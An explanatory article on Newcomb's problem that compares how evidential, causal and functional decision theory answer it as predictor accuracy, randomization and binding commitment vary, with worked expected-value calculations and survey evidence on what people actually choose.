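# How predictor accuracy and randomness change the answers to Newcomb and blackmail problems

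## Newcomb's problem and the three theories that answer it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of which choices are rational given what a person believes and wants. A person faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and keeps whatever is inside. Beforehand, a predictor with a very good record forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The person knows all of this except the forecast, and nobody can now change the contents.

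| | Predictor expected one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960. According to Wolpert and Benford (2010), he never published it but discussed it at length with philosophers and physicists, including Robert Nozick, who published it in 1969. Martin Gardner's games column in *Scientific American* introduced it to a wide readership in July 1973. Gardner's second column on the problem, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), included Nozick's account of the readers' letters. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Most of the other writers thought the set-up was impossible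 or inconsistent, and five recommended some form of cheating.

Philosophers have since devised many problems with the same structure, in which someone predicts what you will do and sets part of your payoffs based on that prediction before you choose. In blackmail problems, the prediction determines whether the victim receives any threat or letter.

In the text that Gardner printed, Nozick gave an argument for each choice. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that the predictor has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you will almost certainly leave with $1,000,000 if you take one box and $1,000 if you take both. The argument for taking both is that the million is already in the opaque box or already absent, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone. This second argument appeals to dominance. One act dominates another when it does better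 in every state of the world that the choice cannot cause. Some readers dismissed the argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that its proponents fully expect to leave with $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes.

### Expected utility

Decision theorists usually compare acts by expected utility. To calculate it, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome of an act (the value the agent places on it) by its probability and add up the results. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing is worth −8. If she doesn't, passing is worth 5 and failing is worth −2. She is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies, and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying therefore has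 an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

A dominance argument works only if the states it considers are independent of the act. Suppose a student decides not to study because studying is wasted effort if she will pass and also if she will fail. Her argument has the same form as the argument for two-boxing, and it is plainly bad because studying raises her chance of passing.

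A state can be independent of an act in two senses: the act may give no evidence about the state, or it may have no causal influence on it. The distinction makes no difference in the student's case, because her studying is evidence about the result only because it affects the result. It matters in Newcomb's problem, where your choice is strong evidence about whether the opaque box is full but has no effect on whether it is. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the two main schools disagree about which kind of independence is required: evidential decision theory requires states that are evidentially independent of the acts, and causal decision theory requires states that are causally independent of them.

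The payoff table above meets the causal requirement. Nozick also drew up a second table that meets the evidential requirement, by sorting the same four amounts according to whether the predictor was right. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 if the prediction was right and $1,001,000 if wrong, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 if right and nothing if wrong. Neither act pays more in both cases, so the dominance argument no longer applies.

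### The three rules

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act whose performance would be the best news. The agent supposes that she has learned that she performs act *a*, revises her beliefs accordingly, and works out how well off she should then expect to be:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Here *s* runs over the possible states, u(a, s) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*, and P(s | a) is the probability of *s* given *a*. The student's calculation above has this form.

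Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Its defenders have formulated it in several ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reviews. David Lewis's version of 1981 is the easiest to set beside EDT. It divides the possibilities into hypotheses *k*, each of which specifies how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She has no influence over which hypothesis is true, so each one enters with its plain, unconditional probability:

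U(a) = Σ P(k) × u(a, k)

For the student, one such hypothesis is that she would pass if she studied and fail if she did not. She gives it a lot of weight, so CDT recommends studying, as EDT does. Someone facing Newcomb's boxes has only two hypotheses to consider, that the opaque box is full and that it is empty.

EDT and CDT are the leading contenders in the field, according to Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, who argue that both face counterexamples and offer functional decision theory (FDT) as an alternative. The fullest statement of FDT among its proponents' papers cited here comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*. They treat a decision as the output of a procedure, a function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. Other systems may run or model the same function, and a good predictor's picture of the agent is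 one example. FDT recommends the output that would be best once the agent counts every place where the procedure is at work, a link that the two authors call subjunctive dependence. As a formula:

W(a) = E[u | do(F = a)]

E stands for the expected value and F for the output of the agent's decision procedure. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means that we set F to *a* by hand and recompute everything downstream of F in a graph of what depends on what, leaving the rest unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT in the same notation, except that the CDT agent sets her physical act instead of F. The predictor made the prediction before she acted, so it is not downstream of her act, but Yudkowsky and Soares place it downstream of F because the predictor reached it by modelling what the decision procedure would output.

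### The rules at 99% accuracy

Suppose the predictor is right with probability 0.99 whichever act the agent chooses, and let each dollar count as one unit of utility. For EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure. This is a slip: their FDT calculation uses the same probabilities and has $990,000.)

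The CDT agent begins with some probability *p* that the box is already full, and uses it for both acts. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more for any *p*. At *p* = 1% she compares $10,000 with $11,000, and at *p* = 99% she compares $990,000 with $991,000 (own arithmetic). She takes both boxes in either case. The predictor's accuracy does affect how much she expects to win. If she knows that she will two-box and knows how good the predictor is, she should put *p* at about 1%, and she will not be surprised to leave with only the visible $1,000.

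An FDT agent first imagines that her decision procedure returns "one box". Because the predictor modelled that procedure, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and her expected payoff is $990,000. If she instead imagines the procedure returning "both boxes", the probability of a full box drops to 0.01 and her expected payoff to $11,000, so she takes one box.

The FDT agent's figures are the same as the EDT agent's, but for different reasons. EDT counts any correlation between act and state that remains after the agent accounts for what she knows, while FDT counts it only if the state depends on the output of her decision procedure. The theories therefore disagree about whether someone who enjoys smoking should smoke in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both cancer and the taste for smoking. FDT recommends smoking, because the lesion does not model anyone's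 decision, and the standard version of EDT recommends abstaining.

### What accuracy means

Authors differ on how good the predictor should be. Nozick wanted near certainty, whereas Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, cites several philosophers who settle for 90% and points out that EDT and CDT already conflict at anything above 50.05%. They also differ, less visibly, in what the percentage measures. The calculations above need the probability that the prediction is right *given the act the agent actually takes*. Neal calls this R and, for simplicity, assumes that it is the same for both acts:

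P(predicted one box | takes one box) = P(predicted both | takes both) = R

A predictor's overall success rate differs from R and can be high when R is not. Suppose 99 in every 100 people take both boxes. A predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone is right 99% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer (own example). Its opaque box is always empty, so one-boxing would not be good news. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce their predictor by its overall record of 99%, but they assume in their model that its accuracy is independent of the agent's act, which makes the overall record equal to R.

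The probability that the agent should use can also differ from the frequency that an outside observer could check, because she knows many things about herself that the observer's statistics ignore. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, she might suspect that she is among the unusual 10% of people whom it predicts wrongly. Neal therefore adds the condition that, given the act she chooses, nothing else she knows while deliberating should move her estimate of the predictor's accuracy away from R. He thinks very high accuracy makes this condition easier to believe, since few people have grounds for thinking they are the one in ten thousand whom the predictor gets wrong.

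### Error, random choice and chance

A success rate below 100% does not show why some predictions fail. The predictor may err because its model of the agent is incomplete or because something disturbs the model. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators working on the same sum, one of which a cosmic ray might hit. Such errors weaken the link between the agent and the model but do not remove it. A predictor may also add errors deliberately by randomizing some of its forecasts, which Neal says it sometimes must do to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. In all these cases, the agent may have made a definite choice that the predictor got wrong.

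Predictions can also fail because the agent randomizes, even if the predictor understands her completely. Neal imagines a population in which everyone uses a random device to choose. Half the people set the device to one-box with probability 0.8, and the other half set it to one-box with probability 0.2. A predictor that always identifies a person's group and predicts that group's more likely choice is right 80% of the time. Understanding people's minds better would not improve its accuracy as long as the device is unpredictable.

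If you decide to one-box with probability 0.8, you can deduce that the predictor expected one-boxing. Its forecast is then certain to be right if the device selects one box and certain to be wrong if the device selects both. Neal's condition fails because your probability of a correct prediction given your act is 1 or 0 instead of R. Nozick excluded such cases by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to base your choice on a random event. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated and compares it to withholding the million from anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

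The effect of randomizing your choice depends largely on who can foresee the result. With unpredictable randomness, the predictor may know that you will toss a coin but cannot know how it will land. With pseudorandomness, the predictor can foresee the result even though you cannot. In Neal's example, you might take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. Until you do the sum, the result is as unpredictable to you as a coin toss, but a predictor that can simulate your thoughts in detail might know it before you start.

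A chance event can be unrelated to the agent's choice and to any prediction of it. In an example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a coin toss has determined whether a box holds £1,000,000 or nothing, and you may take the box or leave it. Your choice neither affects the contents nor gives you evidence about them. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the three theories agree whenever the act itself causes every correlation between the act and the rest of the world. This case has no such correlations, so all three give the box an expected value of £500,000 (own arithmetic). The theories can disagree when a predictor foresees a chance event and acts on both that event and what it expects the agent to do.

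## The evidential view: accuracy decides the answer

Newcomb said that he would take only the opaque box, because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. Benford, who worked with him, recalls the remark in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), an early version of his paper with Wolpert. EDT also recommends taking one box, but with the usual payoffs the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss.

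EDT's defenders agree that the choice cannot change what is in the box. They still count the evidence that the choice would provide, as *Can you control the past?* explains. Richard Jeffrey, who set out the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), saw no effective difference between preferring an act as news and preferring it as an act. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* quotes his reason, which is that an agent who is deciding what to do "makes the news".

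Arif Ahmed's main argument for one-boxing in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) is that it foreseeably returns more, as Schwarz explains in *Why ain'cha rich?*. In *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”* (2011), Ahmed and Price defend the same argument against a proposed counterexample. They suppose a 95% reliable predictor at one point, but Neal points out that their comparison of average returns seems to favour one-boxing at 51% too. Anyone who accepts the argument at 95% therefore needs a further reason to reject it at 51%.

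According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, many solutions concentrate on the case of an infallible predictor. The agent's choice then can't differ from the prediction, so the agent only has to compare a million for one box with a thousand for both. Nozick, who favoured two boxes in the standard problem, defended one-boxing in this case. This simplification can seem harmless when the predictor almost never fails, but it isn't available at an accuracy of 0.6, where the predictor fails four times in ten. EDT's calculation still favours one box at that accuracy.

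A related dispute is about how to read the sentence "If I were to one-box, the predictor would have predicted that I would." Many two-boxers hold the past fixed when they evaluate it, so they count it as false if the agent takes both boxes. On a "backtracking" reading, supposing a different act also means supposing the earlier events that would have led to it, and with them a different prediction. *Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether English requires the first reading. EDT does not depend on how this dispute is settled, because its formula uses only conditional probabilities.

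### Where the threshold lies

Let K be the visible sum, M the large one and R the predictor's accuracy. Since a two-boxer gets K in any case, EDT's calculation for 99% has this general form:

V(one box) = R × M

V(both boxes) = K + (1 − R) × M

One-boxing is better when R × M > K + (1 − R) × M. Collecting the terms in R gives (2R − 1) × M > K, and therefore:

R > 1/2 + K/(2M)

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.5005. Some authors make M only ten times K, which raises the threshold to 0.55. Neal suggests they do this to make it more believable that the agent values every dollar equally.

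The table gives both values for the standard sums (own arithmetic, except that Neal also gives the figures for 0.9).

| R | One box | Both boxes | EDT prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | both boxes, by $1,000 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 | one box, by $19,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | one box, by $199,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | one box, by $799,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box, by $979,000 |

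When the predictor's accuracy is 0.5, the choice gives no evidence about what is in the opaque box, so the expected value of two-boxing is higher by exactly the $1,000 in the visible box. Each percentage point of accuracy above that raises the expected value of one-boxing by $10,000 and lowers that of two-boxing by the same amount.

The predictor may be better at recognising one kind of chooser than the other. Write R₁ for its accuracy about one-boxers and R₂ for its accuracy about two-boxers. One-boxing is then worth R₁ × M and two-boxing K + (1 − R₂) × M, so EDT takes one box when:

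R₁ + R₂ > 1 + K/M

The opaque box is full with probability R₁ if you take one box and 1 − R₂ if you take both, a difference of R₁ + R₂ − 1. The rule therefore amounts to taking one box if doing so raises your probability of finding the million by more than K/M, which is one in a thousand for the standard sums. A predictor can meet this condition even if it is wrong about most one-boxers. If R₁ is 0.1 and R₂ is 0.95, one-boxing is worth $100,000 and two-boxing $51,000 (own example).

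### What "usually right" leaves open

Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that Newcomb's problem is indeterminate because an overall success rate does not fix R₁ and R₂, which EDT needs. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people take one box and that the predictor always predicts one-boxing. It is right 95% of the time, but the opaque box is always full, so every two-boxer gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent who knew this would take both boxes.

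A second predictor could have the same 95% success rate with the same 100 people, but identify all five two-boxers and make its five mistakes among the 95 one-boxers. R₂ would then be 1 and R₁ about 0.947, so one-boxing would be worth about $947,000 and two-boxing $1,000 (own arithmetic). EDT therefore recommends one-boxing with this predictor and two-boxing with the first, even though their success rates are the same.

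Robert Stalnaker's first reaction, which Neal quotes, shows how easily a reader can understand the percentage in Levi's way. Stalnaker thought it obvious that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be about 90% accurate by always predicting that. He soon realised he was wrong about what people choose. If he had been right, the opaque box would always have been empty, and EDT would also have recommended taking both.

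Neal answers Levi by stipulating that the accuracy is conditional on the act, which he thinks is the natural way to describe a skilled predictor. The dialogue in *Riches and Rationality* uses the same definition. This removes the ambiguity, but it also means that a predictor's published record is enough for EDT only if it lists one-boxers and two-boxers separately.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, also claim that the problem is underspecified, but they say it leaves out how the choice and the prediction are related. They use Bayes nets, diagrams that build a joint probability distribution from conditional ones. In the 2009 version they call the one-boxer "Fearful" and the two-boxer "Realist". Fearful takes the probability of each prediction given each choice as fixed by the predictor's algorithm, and then chooses an act. Realist treats the choice and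 the prediction as probabilistically independent, so the predictor sets the probability of each prediction and the agent sets the probability of each choice. No single specification can satisfy both assumptions when the predictor has any skill. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the two are answering different questions and that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox.

Accuracy still matters to Fearful's answer, since they say Fearful should take one box only if the algorithm is accurate enough. Independence means that the prediction is as likely to be "one box" whichever act you choose, so the two accuracies, R₁ and R₂, add up to exactly 1 (own derivation). Realist's predictor therefore always falls short of EDT's threshold.

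Neal replies that a predictor whose forecasts are independent of people's choices has no skill, and the problem is defined by a skilled predictor. He adds that two-boxers do not need to assume independence. A choice and a prediction can be correlated without either causing the other, and CDT does not use that correlation to evaluate the acts. This reply fits the two-boxers Nozick described, who expected to find the opaque box empty. They could not have inferred that from their choice if the prediction were independent of it.

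### The accuracy has to hold for you

Neal's condition that nothing else the agent knows should move her estimate away from R has older counterparts. Ahmed stipulates that nobody facing the problem has evidence that relevantly distinguishes him from the others facing it. Ellery Eells drew the underlying distinction in 1981 between beliefs about a randomly selected participant and beliefs about the particular person who is deciding, and only the second kind should guide her choice.

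The condition can fail even when the predictor is very accurate. Suppose that half of all people lean towards taking one box and half towards taking two, and that 90% of each group follow their leaning. The predictor detects each person's leaning perfectly and predicts that they will follow it, so it is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. A woman who notices that she leans towards one box can infer that the opaque box is full, so she would get $1,000,000 by taking it alone and $1,001,000 by taking both. If she notices that she leans towards two, she can infer that the opaque box is empty, so she would get nothing by taking it alone and $1,000 by taking both. Under EDT, she should take both boxes in either case, although R is 0.9 (own example).

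Philosophers call this the "tickle defence" of EDT, where the tickle is the inclination the agent can feel. It lets EDT agree with CDT whenever the act is correlated with some condition only through an inclination the agent already knows about. In Eells's more general version, whatever disposes a rational agent to an act works through her beliefs and desires, so if she knows those, the act gives her no further evidence. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, also tried to deal with Newcomb problems within his own theory, by looking at how the agent's probabilities change.

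The tickle defence fails if the predictor uses something the agent cannot detect in herself, or foresees how she will reason after her first inclination. Neal also objects that Eells assumes all the participants are rational. Fully rational people would all make the same choice, which would make prediction trivial and violate the condition that the accuracy be R for both acts. The defence therefore does not settle Newcomb's problem for EDT in general, but it shows that R matters only if it still holds given what the agent learns by introspection.

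The more accurate a predictor is, the fewer people it can be guessing about. Suppose it is right half the time about one group and always right about everyone else. That group would make up 20% of people at 90% accuracy, but only 0.02% at 99.99% accuracy (own arithmetic).

With the standard sums, however, EDT can recommend one-boxing even to an agent who strongly suspects that she is an exception. Suppose a predictor has an accuracy of 0.6, but she is 99% confident that it can only guess about her. For her, the probability that it predicts correctly is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.501, which is still above the threshold. Her expected payoff is $501,000 from one-boxing and $500,000 from two-boxing. If M were only ten times K, she would switch to two-boxing once her suspicion passed 50% (own arithmetic).

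Leslie (1991) describes a narrator who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing at the last moment and as randomly as he could. The predictor has been right every time. Because this record is of the narrator's own choices, he has almost no reason to worry that he is an exception. But a person who expects to play again also has a reason to influence later predictions, a motive that Neal excludes from the standard problem.

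### What people choose

Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right with a probability of only 0.6. Neal, himself a two-boxer, thinks many people would still take one. At that accuracy, EDT recommends taking one box, because its expected payoff is $199,000 higher. If Nozick were right about people's behaviour, most people who take one box at 0.99 could not be applying EDT to the stated accuracy, because EDT also recommends one box at 0.6.

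Experiments have given only indirect evidence about this. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larson found that 17 of 19 participants would take one box, but it was unclear whether they understood that their choice could not influence the prediction. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to make this clearer in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Their 40 participants first answered a series of questions about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The experimenters then told them that a computer program had used those answers to predict their next choice. One box held 20 points and the other held either 250 or nothing. The experimenters added that 92% of earlier one-boxers had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of two-boxers.

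At those rates one-boxing is worth 230 points and two-boxing 62.5 (own arithmetic), and 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky suggested that this reflected "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could affect the outcome without believing that it can, rather than evidential reasoning. Neal doubts the experiment itself, because the program did not exist, the stakes were around a dollar, and the participants probably deliberated only briefly. It is also unclear whether they had good reason to think that the stated accuracy applied to them. Ahmed speculates that they thought the program detected their initial inclinations, in which case the tickle defence applies and EDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this.

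*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments in which participants answered very differently at the same predictor accuracy. A game-show host offers $1,000, and a machine has already paid $1,000,000 into the participant's bank account if it predicted a refusal, so refusing corresponds to one-boxing. The machine has made two million predictions without an error. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 participants refused the $1,000, but in the second only 31 of 92 did. For the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence saying that the machine collects information about people before the show, asked comprehension questions about all four outcomes instead of only the two in which the machine is right, and recruited from a different website. They suspect that the change in questions mattered most, because it drew attention to what would happen if the machine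 were wrong.

Both experiments excluded more than two-thirds of the people recruited, and most of those who remained had followed the instructions and understood the problem. Even so, 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the second experiment said that, if they forgot their choice overnight, they would prefer to learn that they had taken the $1,000. Given the machine's record, learning this would mean they had almost certainly missed the million. Few of these participants drew the distinction that defenders of CDT usually draw, that one-boxing would be better news but two-boxing is the better act.

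Neither experiment varied the stated accuracy, so the results can't show whether Nozick or Neal is right. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, come closer to testing this. They deliberately gave no accuracy and asked people how accurate they believed the predictor to be. The visible box held $1 of real money, and the other held $3 or nothing. In a study of 601 people, 45% took one box when an AI system had supposedly predicted their choice, and 42% did when they had first chatted with the system. Only 15.3% did when a random device filled the box.

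With these sums, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 66.7% (own arithmetic). Participants in the two AI conditions estimated the accuracy at 62.1% and 62.9% on average. At 62.1%, the expected value is about $1.86 for one-boxing and $2.14 for two-boxing (own arithmetic), so EDT recommends two-boxing to a person with the average belief. Some one-boxers may have held beliefs above the threshold, but one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates, so a difference in believed accuracy does not explain their different choices.

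In another of their studies, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each one. For about half of them, the supposed AI always predicted two-boxing, so anyone who took one box got nothing. One-boxing became less common over the rounds, but 30.6% of this group still took one box in the last round.

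## The causal view: accuracy does not matter once the boxes are filled

CDT's defenders evaluate an act by asking what would happen if the agent performed it. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, say that anyone weighing a major decision should ask this about each act open to her. They weight each outcome *c* of an act *a* by the probability of the sentence "If I were to do *a*, then *c* would happen".

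David Lewis applies the same idea to Newcomb's boxes in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), and describes his theory as Gibbard and Harper's "or something similar". He takes both boxes because he would be a thousand poorer if he took only one. He reads this conditional without backtracking, so the opaque box would hold the same amount whichever act he chose. Neal cites Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and James Joyce (1999) for presentations of CDT.

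### Why the accuracy drops out

With M and K standing for the large and the visible sum as before, CDT values one-boxing at p × M and two-boxing at p × M + K, where *p* is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. The difference is K, or $1,000, for every value of *p*. The predictor's accuracy can enter only through *p*. If *s* is the agent's probability that she will take one box, then:

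p = s × R + (1 − s) × (1 − R)

With R at 0.99, *p* is 0.01 if she is sure she will take both boxes, 0.5 if she is undecided and 0.99 if she is sure she will take one. R changes *p*, but *p* cancels out when she compares the acts (own derivation). The result also holds if she doesn't value every dollar equally, because taking the second box adds $1,000 to whatever the first one holds, and she only has to prefer more money to less.

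Lewis called it "essential" to use unconditional probabilities here, in a passage that Neal quotes. Replacing P(k) in Lewis's formula with P(k | a) would give EDT's values, and R would matter again. Using the conditional probability counts the million in favor of one-boxing because one-boxing is evidence that the money is there, even though it does not cause the money to be there.

While the agent deliberates, *s* may change, and *p* rises or falls with it. This can't change CDT's answer in Newcomb's problem, because the margin is always K, but it can change the answer in problems where no act dominates, such as Death in Damascus.

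*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives another argument for two-boxing, in which a friend can see into the opaque box and wants you to get as much money as possible. She will advise you to take both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. You know her advice before she gives it, so you can follow it even if she doesn't exist.

We can't always use an imaginary adviser in this way. In the chapter's contrasting example, a rescuer can block one of two mine shafts but doesn't know which one the miners are in. An adviser who knew would tell her to block that shaft. Without that knowledge, her best choice may be to block neither, even though no fully informed adviser would recommend it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent already knows which act a fully informed adviser would recommend, but she would choose a different one if she followed EDT.

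An agent who follows EDT will sometimes pay to avoid information. In one of the chapter's exercises, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the box unless you pay £100,000. Under EDT you should pay, because at the chapter's accuracy of 95%, paying and then taking one box has an expected value of £850,000. If you refuse, you will see the contents and take both boxes, which has an expected value of £51,000 if the 95% still applies (own arithmetic). Under CDT you should pay nothing, since you would take both boxes anyway.

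In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells recommend taking both boxes without relying on dominance. They argue that the causal dominance principle is false and give counterexamples. They instead use a principle that connects rational choice with guidance and with maximizing actual value.

### An infallible predictor

The algebra is the same when R is 1, so under Gibbard and Harper's rule the agent should still take both boxes. Jordan Howard Sobel also defends two-boxing in this case. *Critical Notice Sobel*, a review of one of his books, describes his agent as "sure, or nearly sure" that whatever he does has already been predicted.

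The obvious objection is that CDT's calculation counts outcomes in which a perfect predictor is wrong. If an agent is undecided, so that *p* is 0.5, CDT values two-boxing at $501,000 and one-boxing at $500,000. But she is certain that she will leave with $1,000 if she takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if she takes one. The $501,000 is an average of $1,000 and $1,001,000, and she could receive $1,001,000 only if the predictor were wrong (own arithmetic).

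The causalist can answer that a prediction may be certain to be right even though it would have been wrong had the agent acted differently. If a friend correctly guesses that you will order tea, you could still have ordered coffee, and the guess would then have been wrong. Likewise, if the agent takes one box and finds the million, she would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both. No prediction actually fails, because she doesn't take both. The $501,000 is also not a forecast of her winnings, because once she has decided to take both boxes, *p* falls to 0, and she expects $1,000 from two-boxing and nothing from one-boxing.

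This answer works only if "infallible" means that the agent is certain the prediction is correct. It could instead mean that the prediction would have been different if she had chosen differently, even when that counterfactual is read without backtracking. The contents of the box would then depend on her choice in the sense that matters for CDT, and CDT would recommend taking only one box.

A perfect record might also give the agent some reason to suspect that her choice influences the prediction. Neal notes that Thomas McKay considered this in 2004 but set it aside because backward causation raises too many new problems. Suppose she gives probability *x* to the hypothesis that her choice determines what is in the box. If the hypothesis is true, she gets M − K more by one-boxing than by two-boxing, and if it is false, she gets K less. Her expected gain from one-boxing is therefore x × M −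 K, so CDT recommends one box once *x* is above K/M, or one in a thousand (own derivation). The usual problem excludes this possibility. Nozick ruled out influence on the past, and Neal stipulates that participants disregard the possibility that they are mistaken about the set-up. Without such a stipulation, a CDT agent who takes both boxes has to be at least 99.9% sure that her choice has no influence on the contents.

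By the 1980s, papers such as *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (Hubin and Ross, 1985) and *Infallible predictors* (Sobel, 1988) discussed whether a perfect predictor is different in kind from a nearly perfect one. Nozick's answers imply that it is, since he took one box against an infallible predictor and both boxes in the standard problem. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie (1991) thinks one-boxing is the only rational policy if errors are ruled out, and observes that many people would switch to two-boxing if there were the slightest chance of an error.

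Neither theory's formula supports switching answers at that point. Raising R from 0.9999 to 1 raises EDT's value for one-boxing by $100 and lowers its value for two-boxing by $100, while CDT's margin for two-boxing stays at $1,000 (own arithmetic). Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) that thinking infallibility makes a difference is irrational and reflects a well-documented cognitive illusion. If he is right, Nozick had to change one of his two answers, but the argument doesn't establish which. Neal leaves the perfect predictor out of his analysis because he doesn't see how a participant could be absolutely certain of facing one.

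### Committing before the prediction

Under CDT, accuracy stops mattering only when the predictor fills the boxes. Before then, the agent may be able to influence the prediction, which is why Neal insists that participants have ample time to think after the boxes are filled.

Suppose that the day before the prediction, someone offers a CDT agent a contract that forces her to take only the opaque box, and that the predictor takes such contracts into account. If she signs, the box will be full with probability R, so signing is worth R × M before she pays for the contract. If she doesn't sign, she knows that she will take both boxes, which is worth K + (1 − R) × M. The most she should pay is the difference:

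(2R − 1) × M − K

With the standard sums, the contract is worth nothing at an accuracy of 0.5005, $199,000 at 0.6, $979,000 at 0.99 and $999,000 if the predictor is perfect (own derivation). EDT prefers one-boxing by the same amount at each accuracy. The amounts match because the box is as likely to be filled given the contract as it is given one-boxing, though signing causes it to be filled and one-boxing only indicates that it was.

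The contract has to be binding. If she could break it, she would follow CDT and take both boxes once they were filled, and a good predictor would foresee this. After the boxes were filled, she would even pay up to $1,000 to be released from the contract. A defender of CDT can say that the two payments are consistent, because she makes the first to raise the chance of a full box and the second to get the visible $1,000 when nothing can change what is in the opaque box.

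The contract must also change something that the predictor relies on. If the predictor judges people only by their birthplace or a gene, signing doesn't affect the probability of a full box, and the agent would be giving up $1,000 for nothing. She should refuse unless someone pays her at least that much to sign, however good the predictor's record is. In general, signing is worth M times the increase it causes in the probability of a full box, minus K. When that increase is 2R − 1, this gives the formula above (own derivation).

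### Neal's impersonal problem

Neal devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows nothing about individual participants. It makes the same prediction for everyone, based on *q*, the proportion of the population that would take one box. If *q* is above one half, it fills every participant's opaque box, and if *q* is below one half, it leaves them all empty.

Each participant learns a number R and has good reason to believe that *q* is either R or 1 − R, but doesn't know which. To find a suitable R, the predictor starts with a guess, persuades a sample of people that they face the problem with that value, and counts how many take one box. If the result doesn't fit, the predictor tries another value with new people. It has to deceive these first participants, but once it finds a value that fits, it can truthfully tell later participants that *q* is R or 1 − R.

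Suppose R is 0.8. Before choosing, you think it equally likely that 80% of the population would take one box and that 20% would. You also see yourself as a typical member, so your probability of taking one box is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. By Bayes's theorem:

P(q = 0.8 | you take one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same calculation, if you take both boxes, there is a 0.2 probability that only a minority does so and that the opaque box is therefore full. EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, the same values as with a personal predictor of equal accuracy (own arithmetic). EDT therefore recommends taking one box, while CDT recommends taking both.

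But the argument that one-boxers end up richer no longer works. If the boxes are full, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. If the boxes are empty, one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000. Two-boxers end up $1,000 ahead either way. One-boxers still expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor, because each takes her own choice as a sign of what the majority does.

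The example works only if participants know little about the population and have no reason to think they are unusual. Neal suggests a group such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week, because hardly anyone would know how its members tend to choose.

### Carrying the intuition over

Neal hopes that people who see why they should take both boxes here will do the same when the predictor forecasts their choice from statistics about people like them. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and the books they have read. A predictor there achieves an accuracy of 0.8, perhaps by using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal thinks you would clearly take both boxes if you knew exactly how these things connected your choice to the prediction. Since this is true whatever the connections are, he concludes that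 you should also take both when you don't know them.

John Pollock made a similar argument in 2010 about a case where a predictor uses a gene with two variants to tell one-boxers from two-boxers. If a genetic test showed which variant you had, you would take both boxes either way, so he concluded that you should take both without the test and shouldn't pay $500 for it.

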